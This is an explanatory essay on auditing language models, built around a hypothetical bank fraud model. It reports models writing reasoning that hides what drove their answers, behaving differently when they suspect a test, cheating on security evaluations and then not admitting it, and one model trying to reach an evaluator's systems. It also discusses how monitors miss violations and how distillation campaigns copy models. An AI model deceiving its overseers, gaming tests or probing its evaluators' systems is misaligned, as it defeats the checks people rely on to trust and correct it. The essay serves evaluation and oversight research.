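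Suppose the bank replaces its fraud model with a language model, which reads the whole application, writes a page of reasoning and ends with "flag" or "pass". The fraud officer and the refused applicant would both like to read that page. (This version of the bank is invented too.)

### What the companies show

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it let users read the model's full reasoning, though later models show less of theirs. According to Silicon Republic's *Anthropic’s new Claude model can extend its thinking*, the company thought this would help people check answers and notice contradictions between the reasoning and the reply. It also warned that visible reasoning makes it easier to get around a model's safety measures.

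| Model | What a customer's software receives |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The full reasoning |
| Claude 4 models | A summary; in rare cases, the full text by arrangement with the sales team |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing by default; a summary on request |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | A summary at most |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download | The full reasoning |

The Claude entries come from Anthropic's *Extended thinking* and *Building with extended thinking*. Anthropic tells customers in its current documentation that they never see the raw reasoning. They receive an encrypted copy, which their software sends back so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which is for companies that use Claude through Amazon's cloud, explains that customers still pay for all of the hidden text.

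OpenAI says in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it shows only summaries of its hosted models' reasoning for safety reasons. However, its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that run this downloadable model can include the raw reasoning in responses to developers' software. OpenAI is evidently willing to let developers have some raw reasoning. The difference is probably due in large part to the hosted models being commercial secrets, which gpt-oss is not.

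### Why rivals want the reasoning

A developer can collect a strong model's answers to many questions and train a weaker model to produce the same text. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. When a competitor does it without permission, it is a form of model extraction. The copy gains some of the original's abilities but does not reproduce its weights.

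Reasoning makes better training material than answers alone. If the bank's model returned only "flag", someone copying it would get one word per application and would have to work out what in a ten-page file had led to it. A page of reasoning would add several hundred words showing which documents to compare and in what order.

The table gives the numbers of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

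| Company | Campaign | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The three campaigns disclosed in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, and Anthropic says Alibaba targeted Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models. Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

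In September, three US security agencies made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and said the copying went back to at least late 2024. They also said DeepSeek used this copying to train R1, its reasoning model released in early 2025.

The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic uses these cases to argue for limits on chip exports to China, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that American developers are themselves accused of taking other people's data to train their models. Even so, counts of exchanges and accounts are much better evidence than most organisations offer when they ask for secrecy. Anthropic also has a reason for secrecy beyond its own sales, because a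 copy can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

Hiding the reasoning has not stopped the copying. The Alibaba campaign took place when customers could officially see only summaries of the reasoning, and a competitor can still train on final answers. Anthropic then added further restrictions. In October it said that copiers were extracting 90% to 99% less reasoning and that its filters wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks, says Anthropic* (2026).

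At that rate, a million honest requests would produce fewer than 1,000 wrongful blocks. Bias testers would probably be wrongly blocked at a higher rate than other honest users, because their queries resemble a copier's. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic now charges for some of the requests it blocks.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to users suspected of copying their models. This could damage an assessment more than blocking the tester's account, because the tester would not know that the test had failed and would put the altered answers in the report. A bank should therefore get its supplier to confirm in writing that its test accounts are exempt from such changes.

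The bank also needs to know which model is answering. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. A customer that had assessed Kimi would have assessed the wrong system, and its confidential data would have gone to a company it had no contract with.

### Is the reasoning an explanation?

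Hiding a model's reasoning matters less if the reasoning would not have explained the answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. They gave a model a question, then the same question with a hint about the answer. If the hint changed the model's answer, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often made up justifications for those answers in their reasoning and did not mention the hints.

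Suppose the bank's tester takes 1,000 applications that the language model passed and adds a line to each saying that a colleague suspects fraud. The model now flags 200 of them. If its reasoning is as faithful as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was, 50 of the 200 explanations will mention the colleague. The other 150 will cite payslips and addresses, and a fraud officer would have no reason to doubt them.

Researchers disagree about how much such figures prove. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it. For some models, according to Exame, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Results also depend on the type of hint, so a developer could honestly report very different faithfulness figures for the same model. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish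 and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving a sensible-looking argument each time. Models that write long reasoning were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

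A more direct method resembles the deletion test for feature attributions. The tester cuts the reasoning short, rewords it or inserts a mistake, and then has the model answer. If the bank's model still outputs "flag" without the second half of its reasoning, that half probably had little effect on the decision. Earlier researchers tested Claude models this way, and *Lie to Me* concludes from such work that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model.

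### Reasoning as evidence of misconduct

An assessor can use a model's written reasoning without treating it as a full explanation. If a model writes that it will delete a log file and then deletes it, the reasoning is useful evidence even if it leaves out other influences. Developers therefore use a second model to check the first model's reasoning and actions for violations.

There is some reason for confidence in models' written reasoning. OpenAI and several universities asked 13 models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words, while solving more than 13,000 tasks. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports success rates between 0.1% and 15.4%, so these models had little control over the text. However, all of them are now old. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December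 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. The researchers work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release.

The institute has also found a case in which the reasoning made monitoring worse. In a simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame, it missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has published an explanation. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified, and the institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other experiments, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not show, so an assessor should run the monitor with and without the reasoning and compare the results.

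Asking a model afterwards is an unreliable way to find out whether it broke the rules. The institute gave five models security puzzles with clear rules and ran each model 475 times. All five broke the rules in some runs, for example by looking up answers online. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models often did not discuss the violation in their reasoning, and when the testers asked about it, the models described their conduct as wrong less than half the time.

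The refused applicant can get a reliable answer without seeing the raw reasoning. Because a language model may answer differently each time, the bank can run her application through the model 20 times, then another 20 times with one fact changed. If the model flags the original application 18 times, but only three times when a known employer replaces the unfamiliar one, the bank can tell her that her employer weighed heavily against her. This explanation is based on the model's behaviour and reveals nothing worth using to train another model. Hidden reasoning is a much bigger problem for an assessor who has to find out what went wrong in a single run.

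### What a model's internals can add

While a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to ideas. To find the pattern for "this is a test", they can calculate the average difference between the activations for texts that are obviously tests and those for ordinary texts. They use this difference, called a direction, as the pattern.

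Suppose a toy model has two activations, its current state is (3, 1), and the direction for the idea is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which measures how strongly the idea is present. Researchers can also remove the idea by subtracting 2.6 times the direction. This leaves (1.44, −1.08), for which the same calculation gives zero. They then let the model continue and see whether it behaves differently.

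This is useful because models often behave as if someone were testing them. In a November 2026 study of six OpenAI models, cited by Exame, this suspicion appeared in the reasoning in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. Good behavior in the test may therefore be a poor guide to behavior in real work. The figures count only suspicions that the models wrote down.

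In safety tests published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns associated with tests and artificial situations, and some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. They could not have learned this from the model's answers and written reasoning alone. But a pattern labelled "test" may represent something broader, and any interference can make a model behave oddly. Researchers therefore also remove random patterns of the same size to see how much of the change comes from the interference itself.

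### What each level of access can establish

An outside assessor cannot do any of this without access to the model's internals. The table lists four levels of access. A developer could grant them in a different order, for example by sharing training records but not the model.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What the results can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit inputs and read answers | Error rates, refusals and differences between groups, for the inputs tried |
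| Full reasoning | Read what the model wrote before each answer | Sometimes, why a particular run went wrong; a clean text does not prove that nothing did |
| Internals | Measure and change activations, calculate gradients, retrain a copy | Whether internal signals contradict the reasoning, and whether brief retraining brings out abilities the model did not show |
| Training records | Read the training data, the instructions to human raters and earlier test results | Where a behaviour came from, whether test questions were in the training data, and what the developer already knew |

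Queries are enough to answer the bank's question about recent arrivals, as they were for measuring the error rates of police face recognition. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that many other questions require more access. An assessor with queries alone can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and may miss a rare but serious failure. An assessor who can calculate gradients can search for failures far more efficiently, as the attacks on image classifiers showed. Retraining can uncover abilities that a model still has but has learned not to display. An assessor can also learn from the developer's records where to look, which queries cannot reveal.

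An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 supports them. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send queries did not. Only one team was limited to queries, so the result could partly reflect skill or luck. The experiment also does not show whether the internals or the training data helped more.

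The security objection is serious. A thief who copies the file containing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the whole model without query limits or filters, and does not need 151 million exchanges. Each outside organisation that holds a copy is another target. Training records may also contain personal data, and an assessor may later work for a competitor.

Casper and colleagues reply that an assessor can study the internals without taking them away. The developer can run the assessor's analysis on its own computers and return only the results. It can also provide a secure room on its premises, where assessors use machines from which they cannot remove anything. Contracts can require confidentiality and set penalties for breaches.

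Limiting how much data assessors can export can do a great deal to protect a model's weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the developer lets assessors export 50 megabytes of results a day. Smuggling the weights out at that rate would take 40,000 days, or about 110 years, yet 50 megabytes is plenty for tables and charts. A cap does less to protect training records, because a page of sensitive text easily fits within it.

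These arrangements protect the developer better than they protect the assessment. The developer controls the machines, may see the test questions and could provide a different version of the model from the one it sells. The assessor can rule out such a substitution by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change if the file changes. The conditions of access can also interfere with the work. OpenAI let the British institute use its models' full reasoning, but for a time it asked that only OpenAI's own models process it. According to Exame, the institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. This was a poor condition to accept, given the institute's concern about shared blind spots. Running another company's model on an isolated machine would have addressed most of the concern about leaks.

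### The secret American tests

The United States now has a testing process in which even the rules are confidential. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models qualify. The Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic over the company's supply-chain designation.

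Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out a licensing requirement. It does not mention fairness or explanations, so a bank or police force would learn little about either from the results, even if it could read them.

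The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian unit in the Commerce Department, tested models and published reports on some of its findings. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cites anonymous sources who said officials told the center to stop in June.

In August, the administration told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish its new framework for testing AI models. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies outside that meeting may not take part because they know too little about the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the developers have to release results or say who participated. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief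 executive, Sam Altman, said so.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

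Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the test questions leaked, developers could train models to pass them, and detailed results might show criminals which model to use and for what. If the threshold were public, a developer might also aim just below it. But the companies at the briefing are best placed to do that, and the government has told them about the framework, so withholding it from everybody else does little to prevent gaming.

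Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues for narrower secrecy. The government could classify details that would help an attacker and still publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it. It could also publish which models it has tested and when, which would give an attacker almost no help. At present, outsiders cannot tell whether good tests or political connections led to a favourable result, or to an unfavourable one such as the government's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

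### What developers and the British institute publish

Developers already publish some test results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities, risks and safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute also publishes reports. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 advanced systems, including their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

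| | US framework | System cards | British institute's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | Security agencies | The developer | A government institute that does not sell models |
| What the public can read | The June order, but not the framework or the results | The results the developer selects | Selected methods and results, sometimes with rates for named models |
| Main weakness | Outsiders cannot check anything | The developer judges its own product | Access depends on the developers, and bias is outside its focus |

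System cards are far better than nothing, but the companies that publish them choose what to leave out. OpenAI's card gives figures of 19% and 51% from the British monitoring test, but Exame notes that it omits the number of records behind them. Chance alone could move the second figure by about 14 percentage points either way with 50 records, but by only 1.4 points with 5,000. Publishing the number of records would have shown readers which margin was closer to the truth, and could not have harmed anyone's security.

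The British report on rule-breaking was more informative. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rule-breaking rates for all five models, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute also published the number of runs, so readers can calculate that chance is unlikely to explain that gap but could easily explain the one between GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%). This calculation is rough because it treats every run as independent.

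The institute also disclosed that it had set up one task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve, and that a model had run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, though the institute said it might have worked against weaker defences. The institute said it had since strengthened its systems, but it did not publish instructions for repeating the attempt.

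A bank choosing between two language models can therefore look up how often some models broke the rules in a British test, but it cannot find out whether either model has been through the American test unless the developer discloses it.
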